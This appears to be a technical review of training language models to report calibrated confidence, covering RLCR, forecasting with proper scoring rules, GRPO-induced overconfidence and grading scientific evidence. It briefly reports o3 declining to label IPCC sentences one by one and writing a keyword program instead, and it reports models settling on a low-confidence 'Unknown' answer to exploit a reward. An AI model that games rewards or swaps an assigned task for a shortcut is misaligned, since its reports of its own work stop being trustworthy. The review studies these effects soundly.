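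In mathematics, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy was nearly the same (72.7% against 72.9%). But the second model, trained only to judge whether answers were right, reached the same ECE and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). RLCR's advantage there is that it needs only one model.

Most of the improvement comes from the reward, not from asking the model to reflect. When Damani and colleagues had the correctness-only model write the same kind of analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis, which cut its output by more than half.

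The mathematics model's analyses were generic, so the researchers tried a warm-up before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning the model on 500 of its own solutions with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. ECE in mathematics improved to 0.08 and AUROC to 0.78, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the warm-up. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss was due to a formatting error.

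*Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, MIT EECS's announcement of the work, reports that calibration error fell by "up to 90 percent". That is right for HotpotQA, but on the unfamiliar tasks the error fell by a little over half. The announcement also overstates the proof by describing it as a guarantee of accurate and well-calibrated models. The theorem identifies the behaviour that earns the most reward, but training may not find it.

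Adding this reward does not always make a model well calibrated. With Qwen3-8B, a newer model, RLCR lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several attempts to use a similar reward on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In the longest run, the average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 steps, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. Those runs were only lightly tuned, so they are weak evidence against the method, but they show that the reward alone may not change a model's stated confidence.

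### Grading every number the model might have written

One reason the confidence score can get stuck is that RLCR rewards only the score the model happened to write. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that sampling a score breaks the chain of derivatives that training normally uses to adjust a model. If the model writes 90% and is wrong, it gets a low reward, but that reward doesn't show that 60% would have been better. The model can learn this only by writing 60% in another attempt and getting a higher reward.

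Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid this by grading every number at once. After the model answers, they read off the probability wᵢ that it gives to writing each whole number i from 0 to 100, and minimise

loss = Σ wᵢ (c − i/100)²

This is the average squared error over all the numbers the model might have written. Its expected value is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest to p, for example 67 if p is 0.667. The loss trains only the confidence report, so it gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, but it also doesn't teach the model to answer better.

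The method needed little training, using 2,000 questions and four minutes on four graphics processors. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model and from 0.68 to 0.10 for a Ministral model, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. The same theorem applies to all three, so the difference must come from the models or the training process. Li and colleagues say that good calibration in practice depends on more than the scoring rule.

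### Doing without the number

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, doubt that training should target the model's stated confidence score. They found that a Llama model trained with RLCR gave different scores to the same answer when it was worded differently. Their method, CSR, drops the stated score and measures confidence by how much the model's repeated answers agree.

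During training, the model writes eight answers to each question. A right answer earns one point plus a bonus for the share of the other seven that agree with it. A wrong answer earns only a bonus for the share that disagree with it. Suppose three answers are right, three give the same wrong answer, and two are wrong in different ways. With a bonus weight of 1, each right answer earns 1 + 2/7 = 1.29, each repeated error earns 5/7 = 0.71, and each isolated error earns 1. This should train the model to agree with itself when it is right and vary its answers when it is wrong. At test time, the model answers 16 times, and its confidence is higher when more of the answers agree.

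On Llama-3.1-8B, CSR averaged an ECE of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.83 over four question sets, compared with 0.16 and 0.70 for RLCR. The comparison is a little unfair because the RLCR model answered once, while CSR used 16 answers and a second model to judge which ones matched. Yu and colleagues show that comparing the answers' words instead of using the judge keeps most of the gain. But they tested only short answers, and agreement between long answers is harder to judge.

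CSR can also give wrong answers more reward than right ones on hard questions. The bonus weight rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. At 1.2, if one answer in eight is right and the seven others are all different, the right answer earns 1 and each wrong one earns 1.2. If two are right, they earn 1.17 each, which is still less than the wrong ones. This may partly explain why the Llama model got 27% of HotpotQA questions right after CSR, compared with 31% after correctness-only training.

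### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model that reasons at length has more information about whether it is right after reasoning than before. In CALIBER, Finlay and colleagues have the model state its confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. They score the first confidence against the fraction of the model's attempts at that question that were correct, because before reasoning the model can only judge how hard the question is for it. They score the second against whether the answer it just gave is correct, as RLCR does.

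On mathematics questions, CALIBER's final confidence score had an ECE of 0.028 in a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.092 for a version of RLCR trained under the same conditions. In a 30-billion-parameter model, the ECEs were close, at 0.022 for CALIBER and 0.029 for RLCR, and RLCR had a slightly higher AUROC. Finlay and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint using the same questions on which they report these results, so the results probably overstate every method's performance slightly.

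Swapping the two targets is a better test of the idea. On the mathematics questions, the swap worsened the larger model's ECE (to 0.087) but slightly improved the smaller one's (to 0.024). On three unfamiliar question sets, it worsened ECE for both models. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the larger model's ECE was 0.143 with swapped targets and 0.025 with matched ones. Matching the target to what the model knows at each point therefore seems to matter mainly on unfamiliar questions.

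### Asking about the reasoning too

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, keep RLCR's reward and ask for one more number, r, the model's confidence that its reasoning is sound. With a and b as adjustable weights, the reward becomes

if right: 1 − (1 − q)² − a(q − r)²

if wrong: −q² − br²

The reward for a right answer is lower if q and r differ, and the reward for a wrong answer falls as the model's confidence in its reasoning rises, though the reasoning is not itself graded.

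Together, the two new terms mean that the reward no longer favours honesty. The b term pushes r down, and the a term pulls q down after it. If both weights are 1, the expected reward is highest at

q = p / (1 + p(1 − p))

so a model that is right 70% of the time does best by stating 58%.

That may be why the method appears to help. On unfamiliar tasks, Qwen2.5-7B was overconfident, and its ECE was 0.16 with RL-ARC and 0.20 with RLCR. Its AUROC was 0.54 with both, so RL-ARC made it no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. With only the penalty on wrong answers, ECE was 0.15, although that term doesn't contain q. Perhaps a model that learns to write a low number for its reasoning also writes a lower one for its answer. With Qwen3-8B, AUROC on unfamiliar tasks improved too, from 0.66 to 0.69. Both models were also slightly more accurate with RL-ARC than with RLCR.

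### Unfamiliar questions and round numbers

None of these methods makes the confidence score reliable on new kinds of question. RLCR's average ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks combines errors in opposite directions. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the model got 91.3% right, yet its ECE was 0.30. With so few wrong answers, most of that error must be underconfidence. On SimpleQA, it got 12.1% right and its ECE was 0.34, most of which must be overconfidence. The model seems to have carried over the moderate confidence that suited its training questions. CALIBER reduced the SimpleQA error, but only to 0.30 for the smaller model and 0.40 for the larger one, when both were right about 5% of the time.

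The confidence scores also tend to be coarse. In 2022, GPT-3 seemed to state only percentages that had appeared in its training examples. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that RLCR models mostly use a few round, high figures and almost never state very low confidence. Damani and colleagues found more varied scores on HotpotQA, with many between 40% and 80%, so the pattern may depend on the training questions.

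Rounding itself does little harm. Stating the nearest multiple of 10% adds at most 0.05², or 0.0025, to the expected squared error. But if a model only ever writes 80%, 90% or 100%, training cannot reinforce lower values such as 20%, which would have earned more reward on its wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that eight attempts at a question produced fewer than 5.3 different confidences on average, and that wrong answers rarely came with low ones. A round of fine-tuning beforehand, designed to make the confidences more varied, roughly doubled the number of different values.

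A model can also get stuck giving only low confidence scores. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports that one RLCR model stated only 0, 0.1 or 0.2 on a set of mathematics problems, though a 4-billion-parameter model didn't have this problem. In another run, accuracy peaked at around step 400 and then fell while the Brier score kept improving. The theorem doesn't rule this out, and the p² in it suggests a possible cause. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to an honest model's expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under a correctness-only reward, both would add 0.10. RLCR therefore rewards a model less for improving on the questions it finds hardest. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) instead addresses the conflict by scoring the answer and the confidence separately.

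### The answer key

All of these rewards need a person or program to mark the answer, and the model learns to predict the mark. This can go wrong even on a settled question. On a HotpotQA question about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, an RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence. The answer key has "Lithuanian-born French", and the program accepts only an exact match, so it counts "French" as wrong. A model trained on such marks learns the chance that its wording matches the key, which may be lower than the chance that its answer is true.

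The problem is much worse on contested questions. If a developer reads the magnesium trial and enters "yes" as the right answer to whether magnesium helps people sleep, the model gets the highest reward for answering yes with 100% confidence, which overstates the evidence. The developer could enter "possibly" instead, but then a person has weighed the studies, and the model is only learning to repeat that person's conclusion.

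Immigration has no agreed set of right answers, so a developer would have to choose a side to write an answer key. A key based on polls would avoid that choice, but it would only train the model to predict public opinion.

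## Predicting outcomes that chance decides

Forecasting questions don't need a written answer key, because the event either happens or it doesn't. But a single outcome is weak evidence of how confident the model should have been. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the best forecast is 70%, but the training data records only a yes or a no. In hindsight, the forecast that would have scored best is 100% after a yes and 0% after a no. If p is the chance that the event happens and q is the probability the model gives it, the model can learn q = p only if the training updates from many similar questions balance out at that value.

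A model's calibration depends on the training algorithm as well as the scoring rule. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained forecasting models with a proper scoring rule and found that standard GRPO made them severely overconfident, while two other common algorithms did not.

### One scoring rule, four algorithms

Their first experiment was a simulation. They made up 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, gave each category its own chance of a yes, and drew the answers at random. In place of a language model, they used a set of adjustable numbers that determined the probability, from 1% to 99%, predicted for each category.

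In the second experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on results from a 2022 study. Biologists had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down about 2,000 genes in human cells, one at a time. The model had to state the chance that turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity.

The reward in both experiments was the log score, which is ln q if the answer is yes and ln(1 − q) if it is no, where q is the probability the model gives to yes. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network to predict the reward and subtracts that prediction from the actual reward. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group. Unlike GRPO, neither method divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so Bereket and Leskovec also ran GRPO without that step.

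| Algorithm | Simulation: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | Gene data: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Accuracy here is the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%. In the simulation, standard GRPO training ended with forecasts of 99% for every category with a true chance above one half and 1% for every category below it. These forecasts were on the correct side 75% of the time, so confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points (the ECE in the table), a gap that a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed.

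The error of 0.292 on the gene data is probably higher than a careful developer would get. GRPO's score on validation questions started falling early, which is normally a reason to stop, but Bereket and Leskovec kept training to see where the forecasts would settle. Still, removing one step of the algorithm reduced the error to 0.036 after the same amount of training.

### How the division causes overconfidence

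Under the log score, a small increase in q raises the reward at a rate of 1/q if the event happens and lowers it at a rate of 1/(1 − q) if it doesn't. The average push on q is therefore

p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q)

This is positive when q is below p, zero when they are equal, and negative when q is above p. When both are 0.7, a yes pushes q up with a strength of 1.43 and a no pushes it down with a strength of 3.33. A no is 3/7 as common as a yes but 7/3 as strong, so the two cancel on average.

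Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in strength. Suppose the model answers the question twice, stating 69% and 71%. Both forecasts are scored against the same outcome, and the advantage of the 71% forecast is as follows.

| | If the event happens (70% chance) | If it doesn't (30% chance) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| After subtracting the mean | +0.014 | −0.033 | 0 |
| After also dividing by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

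As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, with two attempts the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. With more attempts the effect is roughly the same, provided the forecasts are close together. Each outcome then pushes by about the same amount, so the average push is proportional to

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

At p = 0.7, the push on q is 0.4 whatever the value of q, so q climbs past 0.7 to the highest value allowed. At p = 0.3, the push is −0.4, and q falls to the lowest value allowed.

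Bereket and Leskovec's own derivation is more general. They find that the expected advantage of a forecast q is approximately

p(ln q − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p)(ln(1 − q) − μ₀)/σ₀

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event happens, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the same quantities if it doesn't. (This leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) When the forecasts cluster around q with a small standard deviation s, σ₁ is about s/q and σ₀ is about s/(1 − q). Substituting these gives 2p − 1 times the forecast's distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations, so the shortcut agrees with their formula.

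If the model is equally likely to state any probability from 1% to 99%, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal, and the division rescales the push without changing its direction. Bereket and Leskovec estimated the advantages for p = 0.7 and found that the division did little harm when forecasts were spread this widely. It favoured overconfident forecasts once the forecasts had clustered around 0.7, and did so far more strongly once they were close to 1. Training can therefore start in the right direction and go wrong as the model settles on an answer.

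Switching to squared error (the Brier score) doesn't help. Under any smooth proper scoring rule, a no has to push q down q/(1 − q) times as hard as a yes pushes it up, so that the two cancel on average at q = p. The division removes that ratio. Bereket and Leskovec trained only with the log score, but they also calculated the advantages for the Brier score and found the same pattern.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, had already encountered the problem when using the Brier score to train a model to predict real events. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. With the division, 39.3% of its forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without it. Extreme forecasts are reasonable for some questions,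 so these shares don't measure calibration, but a forecast of exactly 0 is hard to defend when the question is whether Donald Trump will say "Ukraine" 20 times at a press conference. Dropping the division also caused problems, as some answers then switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish.

### More than two outcomes

An election may have five candidates, and the division can then do other kinds of damage. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, write σₖ for how much the scores of the model's forecasts would vary if outcome k happened. Given the evidence the model has found, outcome k has a true chance of pₖ. They prove that in large groups the division pushes the model towards a different set of probabilities:

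target for k = (pₖ/σₖ) / Σⱼ (pⱼ/σⱼ)

The target is correct only if σ is the same for every outcome. The example below has three outcomes with true chances of 50%, 30% and 20%.

| Relative size of σ for the three outcomes | Target | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 50%, 30%, 20% | None |
| 1, 2, 2 | 67%, 20%, 13% | Sharper |
| 3, 2, 2 | 40%, 36%, 24% | Flatter |
| 2, 1, 2 | 38%, 46%, 15% | Shifted to the second outcome |

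Overconfidence is therefore not inevitable, but it arises when the likelier outcomes have the smaller σ. This happens on a yes-or-no question once the forecasts cluster on the correct side of 50%. The target also changes with the forecasts. If the true chance is 70% and the forecasts cluster at 70%, the formula gives a target of 84%. When the forecasts reach 84%, the target is 92%.

They instead subtract the group's mean and leave out the division. They prove that subtracting the mean keeps the average update in the right direction and shrinks it by only one part in 16 for the groups of 16 attempts they used. Several other research teams that train forecasters also leave out the division.

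In a method called AlphaBet, Ye and colleagues used this version to train GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 1,028 Polymarket events. On each of several dates before an event was decided, the model searched a news archive that ended on that date, read articles, and gave a probability for every outcome. The reward was the negative of the Brier score, which here is summed over all the outcomes and ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst).

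They compared it with two other methods on the same model. BLF has the model keep a written record of its beliefs as it searches, and involves no training. OpenForecaster, from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), trains on questions generated from news stories, with a fixed set of excerpts to read. The test events are from March to May 2026. FutureX is a separate forecasting benchmark.

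| | Polymarket: top choice right | Brier score | FutureX: answer right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| With BLF | 45.8% | 0.671 | 51.1% | 0.592 |
| With OpenForecaster | 42.8% | 0.765 | 52.6% | 0.583 |
| With AlphaBet | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |

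The Polymarket comparison slightly disadvantages OpenForecaster. That model gives a probability only for its top answer, so Ye and colleagues had to split the remaining probability equally among the other outcomes. AlphaBet still did worse than the Polymarket crowd's forecasts on the same dates.

Most of the improvement came from reading the evidence better. When the trained and untrained models forecast from identical articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 lower. Replacing the articles the untrained model found with those AlphaBet found lowered a model's score by only 0.011 to 0.016.

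Ye and colleagues isolated the effect of the division by comparing training runs that were otherwise identical. With the log score as the reward, the model's Brier score on the Polymarket events was 0.687 without the division and 0.779 with it. The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse, even though the log score is a sound scoring rule. With the Brier score as the reward, the figures were 0.673 without the division and 0.763 with it, but about half of that gap comes from 121 unusable answers that received the worst possible score. Among usable forecasts, the top choice was right about equally often with and without the division.

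A proper scoring rule guarantees only that an honest forecast earns the highest average reward. The optimiser can transform that reward before the model learns from it, and the guarantee doesn't cover the transformed reward.

### What resolved events can teach

Even without the division, the choice of proper scoring rule affects calibration. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on the same 7,076 news questions with five rules. The model's ECE fell from 0.110 before training to 0.043 with the log score, 0.057 with the Brier score, and 0.095 with a rule that puts most of its weight on forecasts near 50%. Only 27% of the training events happened, so many of the right forecasts were well below 50%, where that last rule gives little reward for precision. Most of the comparison uses one training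 run per rule, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Chandak and colleagues found a different problem when they used squared error alone, in the form that RLCR uses. Their model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. Under that scheme, an honest forecaster's expected reward is p², where p is its chance of being right, so it gains little from hard questions. They therefore added another point for a right answer, which makes the expected reward p + p². Raising p from 10% to 20% then adds 0.13 instead of 0.03, and honest confidence still maximizes the expected reward because the extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, q. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

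Models learn slowly from outcomes that chance decides. If 100 independent events each have a 70% chance, anywhere from 61 to 79 of them could easily happen, so even 100 outcomes can't reliably distinguish a good forecaster from one that is several percentage points off. Developers therefore train on thousands of events that were decided after the model's training data ended, and they have to check that no later information gets into the training examples. Chandak and colleagues found that over 40% of their selected questions contained the answer, and that training without removing these leaks made the model worse.

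One event can also provide training data for forecasts made on several dates. The right probability may be 30% in January and 80% in March, and the same outcome can score both forecasts. Ye and colleagues got a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.626 by training on several dates per event and 0.668 with one date. The benefit was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

Training on enough events improves forecasts substantially. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes training GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions, with the Brier score and no division. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model rose from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with the best general models in the comparison. The calibration may also carry over to questions that aren't forecasts. Chandak and colleagues' model became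 better calibrated on SimpleQA and two sets of academic questions, although they had trained it only to predict events.

Resolved events are useful for some open scientific questions. "Will a trial with at least 500 people report by 2029 that magnesium improves sleep?" will have an answer, and a model could learn from thousands of similar questions how often early findings hold up. But the model would be predicting what a trial reports, and a trial can be wrong. Until the result arrives, the model still has to weigh the published evidence.

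For distant events, a developer can score a model against other people's forecasts instead of outcomes. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark with questions up to ten years ahead, scores forecasts on unresolved market questions by their distance from the crowd's latest forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes the choice between outcomes and market prices as a trade-off between variance and bias. Prices are less noisy than a single yes-or-no outcome, but a model trained on them also learns the crowd's mistakes.

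### Questions that never resolve

The question "Should a rich country admit more immigrants?" has no resolution date, so developers can't wait for an outcome to grade a model's answer. They could ask related questions that do resolve, such as whether rents will rise in cities that take in many immigrants, and a model might learn a lot about immigration from them. But outcomes show only what followed the policy a country chose, not what would have followed the alternative. They also can't show how much weight the immigrants' welfare should get.

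Some methods score forecasts without using the outcome. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for matching the forecasts of another group. In an experiment with human forecasters, it produced slightly less accurate answers than a proper scoring rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. For people who can't coordinate, looking for the truth may be the easiest way to agree. But copies of one model could agree by making the same mistake. On questions about immigration, the method would reward a model for guessing the other group's politics.

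## Judging how strong the scientific evidence is

Many scientific questions have no set date when they will be resolved, but for some of them a panel of experts has read the studies and published a grade for how well they support a claim. Comparing a model's judgement with the panel's is the closest thing to a direct test of whether the model can tell settled questions from unsettled ones.

### Two grading scales

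In 2010, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gave its authors a common scale for rating confidence in scientific statements. *CLIMATEX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) describes how it works. IPCC authors judge the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence for a statement, and how far experts agree. They combine these two judgments into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. They give no confidence level for statements they consider established fact, such as that humans have warmed the atmosphere.

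These confidence levels are separate from the IPCC's terms for probability, such as "likely" (at least 66%) and "very likely" (at least 90%), and one statement can use both scales. For example, the IPCC considers it very likely that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 2 °C to 5 °C. It has high confidence in the lower figure but only medium confidence in the upper one.

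Many medical panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials traditionally start at high and observational studies at low. The panel then takes off a level or two for problems such as bias, conflicting results, imprecise estimates, or studies of the wrong kind of patient. It can also add a level, for instance when the effect is very large. A panel looking at magnesium and sleep might start at high because there are randomised trials, then take off one level because the studies disagree and another because many are at risk of bias. The final rating would be low, which is close to "possibly" in ordinary language.

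### Guessing the IPCC's confidence

Lacombe and colleagues collected 8,094 sentences from the IPCC's three latest main reports, each ending with a confidence level in brackets. They removed the level and asked models to guess it. The test set had 300 sentences: 50 low, 100 medium, 100 high and 50 very high. (Very low confidence hardly ever appears in the published reports.)

In June 2023, GPT-4 got 44.3% right, or 47.0% when the prompt included four examples with their levels. Three college-educated volunteers without climate training got 36.2%. None of these results is impressive, because always answering "high" would have scored 33.3%.

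The table shows the average guess at each level, counting low as 0 and very high as 3. Both models had four examples.

| Experts' level | GPT-4 | Cohere's Command-XL | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0) | 1.06 | 1.82 | 1.46 |
| Medium (1) | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| High (2) | 1.88 | 2.36 | 1.89 |
| Very high (3) | 1.98 | 2.55 | 1.88 |

Lacombe and colleagues emphasise that the models overstated confidence in the weaker claims. Command-XL was overconfident, since its average guess was too high at every level except the top one. GPT-4's errors look more like trouble telling the levels apart, since it overstated the low-confidence claims by about one level and understated the very-high-confidence claims by about as much. Anyone unsure of the right level will err this way, because no guess can fall below the bottom of the scale or above the top. Still, GPT-4 called only 5 of the 50 low-confidence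 claims "low", so a reader relying on it would rarely have learned that a claim was weak.

Some of the right guesses may have come from memory. GPT-3.5's average guess rose by 0.44 for each step up the experts' scale on the report published before its training data ended, and by only 0.19 on the two published afterwards. The reports also cover different subjects, which could explain part of the difference.

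### Longer reasoning and search

Two years later, the same three researchers repeated the test on newer models in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025). The best model without a search tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 48.7%, barely more than GPT-4 had scored when given four examples.

They also varied how many tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could spend on reasoning. Its accuracy was 41.7% with no reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with between 64 and 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% with 768, and returned to 41.7% with the maximum of 24,576. Its average guess rose from 6% above the experts' average with no reasoning to 21% above with 384 tokens.

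A second test used 1,053 substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has sorted into five groups by how strong the evidence is that they cause cancer. Accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model reasoned at all, and its overestimate of the experts' confidence grew from 16% to 36%.

The paper's title overstates these results. The early gain on the climate statements was 10 sentences out of 300, which could easily be chance, and accuracy didn't keep falling as the budget grew. The increase in overconfidence is more convincing because it appeared in both subjects, but it comes from a single model. Lacombe and colleagues suspect that long reasoning produces spurious or circular arguments. This is plausible when the model has only the claim to reason about, since thinking for longer gives it no new evidence.

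Search had a much larger effect. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 48.7% to 89.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 45.0% to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this to mean that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But the test sentences come from published reports, where each sentence ends with its confidence level, so a search engine could have found the answer. The paper doesn't report a check for this. The result shows that a model can look up a panel's verdict, which is often the best thing to do, but not that it can reach a verdict from the studies.

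In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) tested 19 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, which uses similar confidence levels. The models saw each claim alone, then with a summary of the evidence, then with the known research gaps as well, and finally with the panel's explanation of its confidence. More context generally improved the models' guesses of the confidence level when the question was neutral, but it didn't reliably protect them when a user disputed the right level. The results with the panel's explanation don't tell us much about the models' judgement, because the explanation typically contains the level. Without any context, Mistral-7B got 52.9% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 50.5%, both below the 53.9% that always answering "high" would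 have scored.

### A proper score for grades

Accuracy treats every wrong grade as equally bad, and so does a Brier score that compares the probability of each grade separately. If the panel's grade is low, a model that is certain of "medium" and one that is certain of "very high" both get a Brier score of 2. Koneru and colleagues therefore use the ranked probability score, which takes account of the order of the grades. Let Qₖ be the total probability the model gives to grade k and everything below it, and let Oₖ be 1 if the panel's grade is k or below and 0 otherwise. With K grades,

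RPS = Σ (Qₖ − Oₖ)², summed over k = 1 to K − 1

For a claim that the panel graded low, certainty in "medium" now scores 1 and certainty in "very high" scores 3. Lower is better.

Each term in the sum is the squared error on the yes-or-no question of whether the grade is k or lower. Squared error is proper, so the whole score is too. If panels would grade claims like this one medium 60% of the time and low 40% of the time, the model does best by giving those probabilities. A developer could use the score as a reward for grading evidence, as RLCR uses squared error for answers that are right or wrong.

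### Learning the tone of a field

A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee that the model learns to weigh evidence. Scientists describe weak and strong findings in different words, so a model could score well by learning the difference in style.

In the IPCC tests, a short program that only looked for certain words outscored the human volunteers. Lacombe and colleagues had given OpenAI's o3 all 300 sentences at once, and it declined to label them individually and eventually wrote the program instead. The program labelled a sentence "high" if it contained "very likely", for example, and "medium" if it contained "suggest", and it got 40.7% right. RoBERTa-Large, a small language model with 355 million parameters, got 53.7% after training on the other IPCC sentences, which beat every larger model that didn't use search. It was given only the sentences, not the studies behind them.

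*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on medical claims whose evidence was graded on a four-level scale from high to very low. Tayebi Arasteh trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict each claim's grade from the model's internal activity at the last token. The models also had to choose one of the four grades themselves.

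The median probe had an AUROC of 0.72 and chose the right grade 47% of the time. The grades in the models' answers were right only 22% of the time, with or without eight worked examples in the prompt. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry a signal about evidence strength that their answers don't reflect.

The gap in accuracy exaggerates this. In the test set, 1,501 of the 3,093 claims were graded "low", so always answering "low" would have been right 49% of the time, slightly more often than the median probe. The probe had also learned how common each grade was from 14,425 graded claims, while the models were given at most eight examples. The rank correlations are better evidence. The probe's scores rose with the true grade (a median correlation of 0.34), while the models' stated grades were almost unrelated to it (−0.03 without examples and 0.08 with them).

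The grades are also a problem. Of the 20,611 graded claims, 19,870 describe single trials from a database that automatically scores each trial's risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh ranked the trials by that score and called the top band moderate, the middle band low and the bottom band very low. Only 346 claims came from expert panels. A sentence reporting a trial's result often gives little information about how well the trial was run, so a model's failure to guess the band is only weak evidence that it can't judge research.

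A classifier that used only counts of words and word fragments had an AUROC of 0.79, higher than the median probe's. Adding the models' internal activity to the word counts made the predictions worse. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the probe on two of the three grading systems and tested it on the third, its AUROC was 0.52, about chance.

Fine-tuning a model to state the grade that the probe finds would probably improve its stated grades on similar claims. But the model might learn only which vocabulary goes with each grade. A safer method is to keep the claim the same and change the evidence, so that the model can't infer the grade from the claim's wording.

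### Training a model to weigh experiments

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces EDB-Bio, a large benchmark in which the evidence for a hypothesis can vary. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. The model reads up to 16 results from other experiments and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. Some of the results are closely related, such as the same drug tested on another cell line, and others are deliberately irrelevant. The correct answer comes from an experiment the model doesn't see.

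A second set of questions is about whether certain cancer cells need a gene to grow, and a third is about whether a genetic variant affects a trait. Each of the three sets has 32,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, and half of the hypotheses are true. The marks come from experimental results, as in forecasting, but the task is to weigh published findings.

Igoe and colleagues trained two versions of an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a squared-error reward and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The first version answers immediately, while the second reasons before answering. They trained a third version, the classifier, with the log score, and it outputs a probability directly instead of writing it. They call all three Ibis0.

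| | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3, untrained, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3, untrained, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.07 | 0.82 |

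(The calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE.)

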